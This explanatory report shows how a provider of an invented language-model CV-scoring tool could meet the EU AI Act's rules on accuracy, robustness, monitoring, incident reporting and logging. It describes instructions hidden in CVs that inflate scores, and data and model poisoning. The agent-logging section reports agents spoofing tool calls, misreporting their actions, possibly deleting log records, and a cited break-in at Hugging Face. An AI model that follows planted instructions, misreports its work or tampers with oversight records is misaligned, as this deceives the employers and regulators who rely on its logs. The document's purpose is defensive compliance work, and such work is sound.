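The accuracy statement for the CV tool covers only the version the company tested on 1,000 CVs in October 2027. Six months later, the employer may be receiving different kinds of CV and the supplier may be about to withdraw the model. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the tool's life, so the company has to maintain the declared accuracy or correct the figures.

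### Faults and feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

The most harmful faults in the CV tool look like ordinary results. For example, if the connection to the language model times out and the tool records the missing score as zero, the candidate drops to the bottom of the list and the recruiter has no reason to suspect a fault. A fail-safe design would mark the CV "not scored" and show it to the recruiter. A backup model could continue scoring during an outage, but the company would have to test it separately, because a 70 from one model may correspond to a 64 from another.

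Buscemi and colleagues suggest checking resilience with stress tests and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in conditions close to real use. The company could cut the connection halfway through a batch of 200 test CVs and check that every CV gets either a score or a visible warning.

Accuracy can also fall without any fault. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that changes the format of the images a model receives. The employer could cause the same problem by moving to an application portal that converts every CV to plain text and mixes up the columns.

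Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The CV tool uses a fixed model, so the rule doesn't literally apply, but a loop could still develop if the company retrained the tool every year on recruiters' decisions. In the accuracy test, the tool missed 60 of 300 qualified candidates. Recruiters would rarely open those CVs, so the 60 would enter the training data as rejections, and the next version would learn to repeat the mistake. To avoid this, recruiters can judge a random sample of low-scoring CVs without seeing the scores, and the company can use those judgements for training.

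### Attacks that change the output

Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against several kinds of attack:

- In data poisoning, someone manipulates the training data. This matters if the company fine-tunes its model on CVs that applicants have sent in.
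- In model poisoning, someone tampers with a pre-trained component, such as an open model that the company downloads from an unofficial source.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has designed to cause a mistake.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information, such as another applicant's details.

Instructions hidden in a CV are a form of adversarial input. The recruiter may not see them, but the software extracts them with the rest of the text and passes them to the model, which may follow them and raise the candidate's score. This can happen because the model receives the company's prompt and the CV as one stream of text and can't reliably separate instructions from data.

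The applicant seems to count as an unauthorised third party here, since an invitation to send a CV isn't permission to change the scoring. A candidate who visibly exaggerates, for example by calling herself outstanding, hasn't attacked the tool, although the company should check that such words don't raise her score.

No known defence stops every hidden instruction, so the company should also limit what a successful one can do. If the component that reads CVs can't send emails or open other candidates' files, a hidden instruction can corrupt one assessment but not much else. Under Recital 76, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should also take account of the underlying IT infrastructure.

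Some providers can reuse the work they did to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under the AI Act's new Article 42(3), a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy or on robustness against ordinary faults.

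### Six technical controls

Buscemi and colleagues match Article 15 with checks such as adversarial testing, drift detection and handing control to a person after a failure, but they don't measure how much accuracy any of these adds. A figure from another product would be a weak guide anyway, because the benefit depends on which errors a tool makes, so the software company should run its test CVs with and without each control to measure the benefit. The CV tool and the results given for it here are invented.

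In **retrieval with source checking**, the tool finds relevant passages in a set of documents, gives them to the model, and requires every statement in the answer to cite a passage that supports it. When the tool summarises a job candidate, the passages come from the candidate's CV. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted phrase appears in the CV, and a second model can check whether the phrase supports the statement.

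If this checker is as good as the grader in the accuracy test, it will catch 90% of unsupported statements and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. Deleting everything it flags would cut the share of unsupported statements from 3.5% to about 0.4%. This would require 100,000 extra checks a month and would also remove one in twenty sound statements, some of which might have persuaded the recruiter. The control fails if the search misses the relevant passage or the source is wrong. For example, if a CV falsely claims a degree, it will still support a summary that repeats the claim.

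**Structured output validation.** The model fills in fixed fields, and ordinary software checks them. The software can reject a score of 180 out of 100 or a job that ends before it begins, then prompt the model to try again. The checks take very little computation, but they can't detect a plausible error, such as a job that ends in the wrong year. Compulsory fields can also cause errors, because a model that must supply a graduation year may invent one. Every field therefore needs a "not stated" option.

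When the tool's confidence in a score is below a set threshold, it passes the CV to the recruiter without a score. Suppose it does this for 150 of the 1,000 test CVs, including 55 of the 100 it got wrong. It then makes 45 errors in the remaining 850, so its accuracy is 94.7% on the CVs it scores, up from 90% on all 1,000.

The company must declare that the higher figure covers only 85% of applications. The employer has to read the other 1,500 CVs a month by hand, which takes 75 hours at three minutes each. The control fails if the model gives a wrong score with high confidence, or if a busy recruiter treats "no score" as a bad score. The company should also check whether the tool declines to score some groups of candidates more often than others.

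With repeated sampling, the tool scores each CV several times and uses the median score or the majority decision. The runs aren't independent, so voting improves accuracy less than it would if they were. A majority of five independent runs, each right 90% of the time, would be right about 99% of the time. In the company's consistency test, only 7% of CVs moved on or off the shortlist across five runs, so voting could change the outcome for those CVs at most. If the model undervalues career breaks, it will do so in all five runs, and voting won't correct the error.

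Five runs also cost about five times as much as one. It is cheaper to repeat the scoring only when the first score falls within, say, five points of the cut-off, where random variation is most likely to change the result.

**Input screening.** Before the model processes a CV, the tool checks for unsupported languages, unreadable scans and hidden text. One way to detect hidden text is to compare the extracted text with the text visible on the page.

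Most of the CVs the screen flags may be false alarms. If 50 of the 10,000 monthly CVs contain hidden instructions and the screen catches 90% of them, it finds 45. If it also flags 1% of the others, it adds about 100 false alarms. Some of these may come from templates with hidden text or scanners that add a text layer. A person should look at flagged CVs, and the tool should never reject them automatically. Screening also misses instructions written as ordinary visible text.

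**Fixed model versions.** The company uses the dated version specified in its contract with the supplier and replaces it only after testing. It misses improvements in the meantime, and the supplier will eventually withdraw the version. A fixed version can also give different answers to the same input, even if the supplier doesn't change its filters.

The company can't add up the separate benefits of these controls, because two of them may catch the same errors. It has to measure the combination it intends to sell.

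### When a change is a substantial modification

Before replacing the model, the company has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. If it is, the result counts as a new system under the Act and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

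Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance data, and has it analyse candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be substantial if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them. He finds it harder to classify extending the tool to all advertised jobs, routine retraining, new scoring weights or a new underlying model.

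The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026. On the present text, the likely answers for the CV tool are:

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting a typing error in the prompt, with the same test results | No | Purpose and compliance stay the same |
| Moving to a new model version under a documented plan, after passing its tests | No | The company planned the change |
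| Moving to a different model without a plan, with a noticeably different shortlist | Probably | The old evidence on accuracy and discrimination no longer applies |
| Changing the prompt to rate personality from cover letters | Yes | The company assessed a different purpose |
| Updating a list of recognised degrees from a source in the plan | Normally not | The company planned routine updates |
| Adding candidates' social media profiles as a source | Almost certainly | The new data creates new risks of discrimination |
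| Extending the tool from office jobs to warehouse jobs | Probably | The company tested only office jobs |

It isn't clear when a change "affects" compliance. On the broadest reading, even a change that improves accuracy would count, which would give providers a reason to leave errors uncorrected. Schnurr suggests asking whether the change creates new or greater risks, or significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. This test is more sensible, but higher overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a change is harmless, because the new version may still be worse for some people, such as those with career breaks.

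The definition also applies no matter who makes the change. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the tool could undergo a substantial modification before the software company knows, which is another reason to insist on a fixed version.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are expressly not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Switching from one fixed model to another isn't continued learning, so the provider has to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general definition to argue that the switch isn't a substantial modification.

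Annex IV requires a detailed description of predetermined changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant, so a statement that "the model may change from time to time" shouldn't be enough. For the CV tool, the plan could cover new dated versions of the model from the same supplier, with the same inputs and purpose. It would specify the tests, the pass marks, who approves the switch and how to return to the old version. A version that failed a test would fall outside the plan.

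Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broader initial assessment means fewer new assessments later. Providers could abuse this by planning for almost every change in the initial assessment. They could also make many small changes that together produce a very different tool. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on cumulative changes, while weighing them against the extra burden.

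Small losses can add up over several updates. If the company allows each update to lose up to three percentage points of recall (the share of qualified candidates the tool finds), four updates that lose two points each will all pass, and recall will fall from 80% to 72%. A provider should therefore compare every new version with the declared figures as well as with the version it replaces, which takes little extra work if it has a good test set.

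Even when a modification requires a new conformity assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's Blue Guide on EU product rules, which Schnurr cites.

### Testing a new version before the switch

A regression test checks whether a new version is worse at something the old one did well. The company first sets the test's pass marks, then runs both versions on the same CVs, applying the cut-off it plans to use for each version.

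Suppose the test includes 300 qualified candidates. The old version shortlists 240 of them and the new one 243. The new version finds 18 people whom the old one missed, but loses 15 whom it found. The 95% interval for the change in recall is approximately

(18 − 15) / 300 ± 1.96 × √(18 + 15 − (18 − 15)² / 300) / 300

which runs from a loss of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 4.8. If the company has set the largest acceptable loss at three points, the new version narrowly passes.

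The company has also collected CVs from 100 qualified candidates with career breaks. The old version finds 60 of them. The new one finds 52, missing 11 that the old version found and finding 3 that it missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The result isn't conclusive, but the company shouldn't release the new version on this evidence, because narrowly failing to prove harm doesn't give it reason to believe that these candidates will be no worse off.

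The regression test should also repeat the consistency runs, the check for unsupported statements and the simulated faults, and include a set of CVs with planted instructions. If none of 300 planted instructions changes a score, instructions of that type probably succeed less than 1% of the time. Attackers will try other types, so the company should keep adding new types to the set.

Once a version passes, the company can run it in the background on real applications while recruiters see only the old scores. Using the new scores for some candidates is legally riskier. Schnurr notes that an authority could treat such a trial as deploying the modified system rather than developing it, in which case a new conformity assessment might be necessary. After the switch, the company should keep the old version available for as long as the supplier allows.

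### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to evaluate whether it still complies. Employers can supply the data, or the provider can obtain it elsewhere. The provider must have a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The 2024 text gave the Commission the power to impose a harmonised template for the plan. The European Union removed that power in the Omnibus to give providers more flexibility, and recital 41 describes the template due by 2 September 2027 as voluntary. The software company shouldn't wait for the template, because its contracts with employers must already provide for access to CVs, scores and recruiters' decisions. Most of this material will come from the tool's logs.

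A simple plan for the CV tool is to check 200 randomly chosen outputs a week against the declared accuracy of 90%. The sample must include candidates the tool left off the shortlist, since otherwise the check can't find suitable candidates the tool missed. Two recruiters judge each CV, as in the original test. At three minutes per CV for each recruiter, this takes about 20 hours of their combined time a week.

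Some weeks will be worse than others by chance, so the company needs an alarm level below 90%. For a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, it is

0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 86.5%

If true accuracy falls to 85%, a week's result will be below the alarm threshold about 72% of the time. The chance of missing the drop two weeks in a row is about 8%. The company should expect two or three false alarms a year.

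(These figures use the normal approximation. Since the number of correct outputs is always whole, the exact results depend on where the company draws the line. With an alarm at 172 correct outputs or fewer, it catches the fall in 68% of weeks and has false alarms in 4.3%. At 173 or fewer, the figures are 75% and 6.7%.)

The weekly check is poor at detecting smaller falls. If accuracy drops to 88%, it raises an alarm only about 26% of the time. Pooling four weeks gives 800 outputs and an alarm level of 88.3%, and this check would detect a fall to 88% about 59% of the time. The company can use both checks, but it will then have more false alarms.

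Overall accuracy can also understate the harm to candidates. If the whole fall from 90% to 85% came from missing more qualified candidates, recall would drop from 80% to 63%, so the company should track recall separately. A weekly sample would contain only about six qualified people with career breaks, which is too few to monitor recall for that group, so the company needs a larger test for them every few months.

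Measures that don't require anyone to judge a CV can give earlier warning. The tool can track the number of unreadable files, unexpected languages and declined cases, and the share of candidates it shortlists. None of these measures accuracy, and a rise in the shortlisted share may just mean that a vacancy attracted better applicants, but a sudden change is a good reason to take an extra sample.

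When an alarm goes off, the company should immediately check a second sample and look for changes in the model, the prompt and the incoming CVs. If the tool no longer complies, Article 20 requires the company to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform the employers. The company could correct the instructions by lowering the declared accuracy to match the bad results, but the new level would still have to be appropriate.

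### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets the deadlines for reporting it:

| Result | Latest date for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
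| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the CV tool discriminated against applicants in four countries, the company might have only two days to report it.

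These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system.

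The deadlines run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. The reference to the deployer may cover only cases in which the deployer has to report because it can't reach the provider. But suppose an employer discovers discrimination on 1 March and tells the software's provider on 10 March. If the deadline runs from the employer's discovery, a 15-day deadline expires on 16 March, and the provider has six days left. The provider should count from the earlier date and require employers to pass on complaints at once, as Article 26(5) already does for serious incidents.

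A wrong answer from a language model can be a serious incident if the model is part of a high-risk system and the answer contributes to one of the harms listed in the Act. If a model in an emergency triage system rates a heart attack as non-urgent and the patient dies, the provider must report it under Article 73. This applies even if a nurse decided to follow the rating, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm. The same answer from an ordinary chatbot wouldn't fall under Article 73, although the model's supplier may have its own duty to report if the model poses systemic risk.

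If the CV tool misreads one date, that is normally just an error, even if the candidate misses out on an interview because of it. If the tool consistently scores people with career breaks too low, and most of them are women, the result may be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident. This can be true even if each candidate loses only six points and no individual score looks absurd.

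It is hard to tell when an error has become a breach of fundamental rights law. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted a report on every wrong graduation date, although on a literal reading any inaccurate record that breached the GDPR would be a serious incident, because data protection is a fundamental right. But waiting for a court to confirm discrimination would also be wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and a warning after a final judgment would come years too late. The company should report once it has good evidence of a discriminatory pattern, and keep isolated errors in its monitoring records.

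The Commission had to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the consultation ran until 7 November 2025 and the final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

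There is also dispute over which incidents involving the most advanced models must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. If the software company traces the low scores to one sentence in the prompt, it should save the prompt, the model version and the affected outputs before it changes anything. In the meantime, it can switch off the scoring and have recruiters read the CVs themselves.

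## Designing the log

After an incident, the software company can save the affected prompts and outputs only if the tool recorded them at the time. Article 12 requires logging but, for most systems, lets the provider decide what the log contains.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12(1), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. A spreadsheet that recruiters fill in by hand isn't automatic, but a recruiter can still type a reason for rejecting a candidate if the tool saves it with the time and the recruiter's user name. Because the duty lasts for the system's lifetime, an update mustn't make old records unreadable or leave a gap in the log between versions.

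The company should make the basic record compulsory and let employers choose only whether to add detail. A tool whose logging the employer can switch off might literally satisfy "technically allow", but it provides no traceability while the log is off, and Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

The log must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

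- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72
- the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26(5)

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, takes its definition of "presenting a risk" from EU market surveillance law, under which the potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. For AI systems, only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights count. Consistently low scores for people with career breaks might meet this definition. That pattern is visible only across many ordinary scores, so the tool has to log those as well as errors.

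To help identify substantial modifications, the log should cover changes in how people use the tool as well as changes to the software. If the log links each score to the job description, the company can notice when an employer starts using the tool for warehouse jobs, a use the company never tested.

The log has to cover candidates the tool left off the shortlist as well as those on it, so that the company can check the tool's accuracy each week. The tool should also present its errors, unscored CVs and shortlisting rates in a form recruiters can read without a programmer's help, so that the employer can monitor it.

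Article 12(3) has a list of compulsory fields, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. These systems must be able to log at least:

- the start and end of each use, with dates and times
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

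The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems. No provision expressly requires the CV tool to log the CV, the score or the recruiter's name, so the company has to use the three purposes to decide which fields to log. As with accuracy, a single rule would be hard to write because the products vary so much, but without one, two providers can log very different things and both believe they comply.

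### Whether to log full prompts and outputs

The most important logging choice for a language model product is whether to record the model's full input and output text. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or outputs.

The text of Article 12 supports a good argument against a general duty to log every input. It covers events that are relevant for the article's purposes, not everything the system processes. Even for biometric identification, the only input data on the compulsory list is the data that led to a match. It would be odd if a CV tool had to log every input when a system that searches crowds for suspects doesn't have to.

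Privacy is the other main objection. A CV contains an address, a career history and sometimes a photograph or details of an illness, and a full log would store a second copy. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, allows providers to limit what they log to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data.

The argument for logging the full text is based on the purpose of traceability. Under prEN 18229-1, an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. With a language model, the evidence is often in the wording. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 68 that a CV contained hidden instructions or that the summary mentioned a qualification the candidate doesn't have. Punzi and colleagues list the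 logging of inputs, outputs and metadata as evidence for Article 12, though only as one example.

Article 12 probably doesn't require every high-risk system to keep every prompt word for word. But a company whose tool scores people should be able to recover the exact prompt and answer for each candidate, because it can't investigate a complaint properly without them.

The company can store each CV and each version of its prompt template once, and log references to them instead of copying the complete prompt into every log entry. It should also log a hash of the CV, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash can confirm that a file is the one the tool read, but nobody can recover a deleted CV from it.

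The company has to store the model's full answer because it may be unable to generate the same answer again. Storage cost is a poor reason to leave it out, since 10,000 applications a month need only about 100 megabytes if the extracted text, the answer and the other fields take up 10 kilobytes per candidate.

One possible compromise is to log full details for only a sample of cases. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes three tiers of record: lightweight records with only the required fields, sampled records with abbreviated context, and full records. A sample is enough to estimate accuracy but not to handle complaints. If the tool kept the full text for one candidate in ten, there would be a 90% chance that the text for a candidate who complained was missing.

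### What the draft standards ask for

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that, of the two draft standards on logging, the international one supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. The European standard also contains the table that matches its clauses with the Act's requirements, and a presumption of conformity depends on that table. The standards bodies divide work this way under the Vienna Agreement of 1991 to avoid duplication.

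prEN 18229-1 therefore starts from the law. The provider must decide how much traceability the system's purpose calls for, and examine the hazardous situations it has identified to see which extra requirements apply. One question is whether the harm is irreversible, which affects how long the provider must keep the logs. According to DIN's contents list, the draft has separate clauses on events for each purpose in Article 12, and on reassessing the choice of events continually.

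The draft's definition of an event includes changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality, as well as expected changes that don't happen. For example, if a recruiter should look at every candidate who scores between 65 and 70 but never opens one of the CVs, that omission is an event, and a log that records only clicks won't capture it.

Under ISO/IEC's standard, a log entry can have a time, a source, an event code, the content itself and a severity level. Providers must choose which events to log according to risk and, where necessary to manage risk, make it possible to trace connections between entries. They must also explain their choices in the technical documentation, including the precision of the timestamps, any storage limits, and what the system does if the log fills up. The safest option for the CV tool is to stop scoring when the log is full, because nobody could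 check the unlogged scores later.

*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the other clauses of the international draft. The three triggers for logging are ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. When an error occurs, the log must record the error message, its severity and what the system did next, such as retrying or switching to a fallback. The log should identify users only where privacy permits. The draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, although an annex has a sample data structure.

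Neither draft is likely to give the software company a complete list of fields to log for a CV tool. The company may therefore choose poorly, but it will have to justify its choices in writing.

Neither standard appears to be final. According to Smith, by June 2026 the international one had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, also lists the international standard as a final draft. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to the CV tool. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

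The European draft also relies on a risk management standard that isn't finished, which matters because the provider has to choose which events to log based on risk. The company can't wait for these standards to be finished and still design its database in time, so it should design the log around the three purposes now and leave room for more fields.

### A record for one CV

The invented record below shows what the tool logs about a candidate who applies for an office job in March 2028. The letters refer to the points of Article 12(2): (a) for risks and substantial modifications, (b) for the provider's monitoring and (c) for the employer's monitoring.

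| Field | Example | Purpose | What nobody can establish without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier and time | Application 48213; 14 March 2028, 09:42:17 UTC | a, b, c | Which score belongs to a complaint, and whether it came before or after a change |
| System and model version | Tool 3.2; model dated 14 September 2027 | a, b | Whether a new version caused a shift in scores |
| Prompt template version | Scoring prompt 14 | a, b | Whether a faulty sentence in the prompt affected this candidate |
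| References to input | CV file, text extracted from it, job description version 2 | a, b, c | Whether the tool misread the CV or the model misjudged it |
| Retrieved documents | List of recognised degrees, edition of 1 March, entry 212 | a, b | Whether the tool relied on an outdated or wrong source |
| Settings | Temperature 0; cut-off 70 | a, b, c | Why the score wasn't high enough |
| Output | Full text of the model's answer | a, b | What the model stated about the candidate |
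| Validation results | All fields valid; one of ten statements flagged and removed | a, b | Whether the checks worked, and what they changed |
| Score and result | 68; not shortlisted | a, b, c | What the recruiter saw |
| Recruiter's action | CV not opened before the vacancy closed on 28 March | b, c | Whether a person reviewed the result |
| Error | First request timed out; second succeeded | a, b, c | Whether a fault affected the score |

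(Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words.)

Suppose the candidate complains in June that the tool ignored her degree. The company can compare the CV, the extracted text and the model's answer. If the degree is in the CV but missing from the extracted text, the software that reads the file is at fault, and other CVs with the same layout probably have the same problem. If the degree is in the extracted text but missing from the answer, the model or the prompt is at fault. If it is in both, the company can check whether the list of recognised degrees left out her university. Without the extracted text, the company couldn't tell the first two faults apart.

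The cut-off is easy to forget because it isn't part of the model. In an example from Solozobov, a fraud detection system gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72 when the cut-off for review is 0.75, so the transaction goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. The investigators need to know whether the score was wrong or the cut-off was wrong for that kind of transaction. Solozobov points out that many logs have enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. In the CV tool, a log without the cut-off would show a score of 68 but no reason for the result.

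The events shown as one record in the table happen over two weeks, so the tool should add a new entry for each event, linked by the application number, and never overwrite an old one. If the recruiter moves the candidate onto the shortlist and later removes her, a single "current status" field would preserve only the removal.

Some events aren't specific to one candidate, such as an administrator lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 or the company installing a new prompt. For each of these, the log needs an entry with the old and new values, the time and the person responsible. Without that entry, the company could see that prompt 14 replaced prompt 13 but not who approved the change.

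The company also has to search across records for signs of discrimination. Punzi and colleagues ask providers which outputs or patterns they treat as signs of risk, such as a system repeatedly rejecting candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds. They suggest automatic alerts when a measure such as the difference in selection rates between groups passes a set limit. The record above has no field for career breaks, so the company would have to work them out from the employment dates in the extracted text. It couldn't do this if it had stored only a hash of each CV and the employer had deleted the files.

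### Why rerunning the model is not enough

A provider might hope to save space by storing only the inputs and running the model again if someone complains. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, give four reasons why a system's behaviour may be hard to reproduce:

- The model may choose its words partly at random.
- The documents it retrieves may have changed.
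- The supplier may send the request to a different model without telling the customer.
- The supplier may have updated the model or the software around it.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and tiny rounding differences in the supplier's computers can change which of two almost equally likely words it selects. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

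Suppose the company reruns the candidate's CV and gets 71, one point above the cut-off. The new score is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the logged 68 was false or that she should have been on the shortlist. If 20 of 50 reruns put her above the cut-off, the original result depended heavily on chance, and the employer ought to look at her application again. The reruns still can't establish what the model wrote on 14 March.

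The software company can examine its own logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but not the inside of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access and consider it the most common position for an investigator. The exact text the model received before answering is among the evidence that disappears fastest, and few systems store it. The company should therefore test that it can rebuild this text, character for character, from the references in its log. If it can't, it should store the assembled prompt.

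### Logging an agent

The record becomes more complicated if the company turns its tool into an agent, which chooses its own sequence of steps and uses other software to carry them out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is also a good first draft of the list of events to log.

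One rejection might involve these events:

| Time | Event | What the entry needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:42:17 | A reading agent opens the CV | Agent and version, tool and file it used, permission it acted under |
| 09:42:25 | It passes a summary to a scoring agent | Sender, recipient and exact text |
| 09:42:31 | The scoring agent asks to send a rejection | Score, model version and proposed message |
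| 09:42:32 | The email software holds the message for approval | Rule it applied |
| 10:15:04 | A recruiter approves it | Person, right to approve, and what was on the screen |
| 10:15:05 | The email software sends it | Message, recipient and confirmation |

The hand-off at 09:42:25 is the easiest event to miss. If the reading agent's summary leaves out the candidate's degree, the scoring agent may reject her even if it works correctly. The two agents may also come from different companies that use different identifiers and keep their logs for different periods. Solozobov calls this evidence fragmentation. He judges that agents can fill none of the six parts of his proposed decision record, while a system of fixed rules can fill five. These ratings are his analysis, not measurements, and an agent with one shared identifier for every step should do better. They still suggest that the company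 should agree on that identifier with its partners before connecting the agents.

The log needs to record who held each permission and when. If the employer withdraws a recruiter's right to approve rejections on 1 April, the log must still show that she had it on 14 March.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This could happen to an agent that remembers earlier cases and adjusts to them. It is hard to see how a provider could show consistent performance for a system whose changes it can't follow. If the agent has a memory, the company should log what the agent adds to it and which memories it uses for each candidate.

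The record must also come from outside the agent. An agent's report that it checked a reference or sent an email is itself language model output and may be wrong. The email software's log entry is better evidence that the message was sent. An agent that can edit its log could also delete the record of its mistakes, whether because of an attack or in pursuit of its task.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so someone who relied on the agents' own account of their actions could have been misled.

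Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the log store and the cryptographic key that signs the records out of reach of any tool the agent can use. The signature makes later changes detectable, but it can't prevent deletion or show that the record is complete or that its claims are true. If part of an agent's work never passes through the recording software, the log will lack it. The company should therefore treat a missing record as a failure. The email software could, for example, refuse to send a rejection that has no matching log entry.

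The paper also compares existing record formats, mainly from software development. Some formats record how a developer built a program or which components it contains. Others record what happened during one run, or protect a statement against changes. The paper finds that none of them links an agent's session to the result it affected, such as a particular change to a program's code. A company could therefore have a complete transcript and a faulty result and be unable to connect them.

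Their proposed format adds that link through a separate signed statement that connects the sessions to the outcome, which for recruitment would be the decision on application 48213. The format requires a session identifier, the name and version of the software that runs the agent, and a timeline of events. It can also distinguish the model that the software requested from the one that answered, which would help the company detect if another model was substituted without notice. These model fields are optional, so the company should make them compulsory for its tool.

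Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, so the company has a commercial interest in such records. They also describe their system without reporting how it performs in use. Their point about the missing link is still convincing, because it follows from what the formats contain.

### When the log cannot answer the question

A log can be automatic, complete and protected against changes and still not show whether anyone could have stopped a bad decision. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a log may satisfy Article 12 but be useless as evidence of human oversight under Article 14.

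His argument concerns yes-or-no questions about particular events. He thinks answering one requires a record that connects the events to the relevant legal category (he calls this typing) and contains the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether someone had authority at the time.

Suppose an employee applies for another job in the same company. An agent opens her personnel file, which includes sick leave, and then scores her application. The agent has permission for both actions, but a bare list of them doesn't show whether it used health data in the score. The record also has to identify the file as containing health data (the typing) and show whether text from it reached the scoring prompt (the relation). With only one of the two, an authority would have grounds to suspect that the agent used health data but could not make a finding.

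For oversight, Janssen asks whether a person was able to intervene. The entry "approved by recruiter, 10:15:04" isn't enough to show this. The log must also show that the recruiter had the right to refuse and could still have stopped the email when she saw it. A recruiter who is able to intervene may still not review the case. If she opened a list of 120 proposed rejections at 10:14:50 and approved them all 14 seconds later, she can't have read them. The company should log when the list appeared on her screen, because the approval alone would make her review look more thorough than it was.

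Article 12 may already require more than Janssen assumes. The log must help the employer monitor the system and provide traceability suited to the system's intended purpose. If the instructions for use call for a recruiter to review every result, a log that omits the review arguably breaches Article 12 itself. On this reading, the gap between Articles 12 and 14 is smaller than he suggests.

But the objection depends on a generous reading of a vague provision. Only for remote biometric identification systems does the Act expressly require logs to identify the people who verified a result, and a provider could argue that the legislators meant to exclude other systems from this requirement. Janssen describes this part of his argument as open to challenge, and doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular data format.

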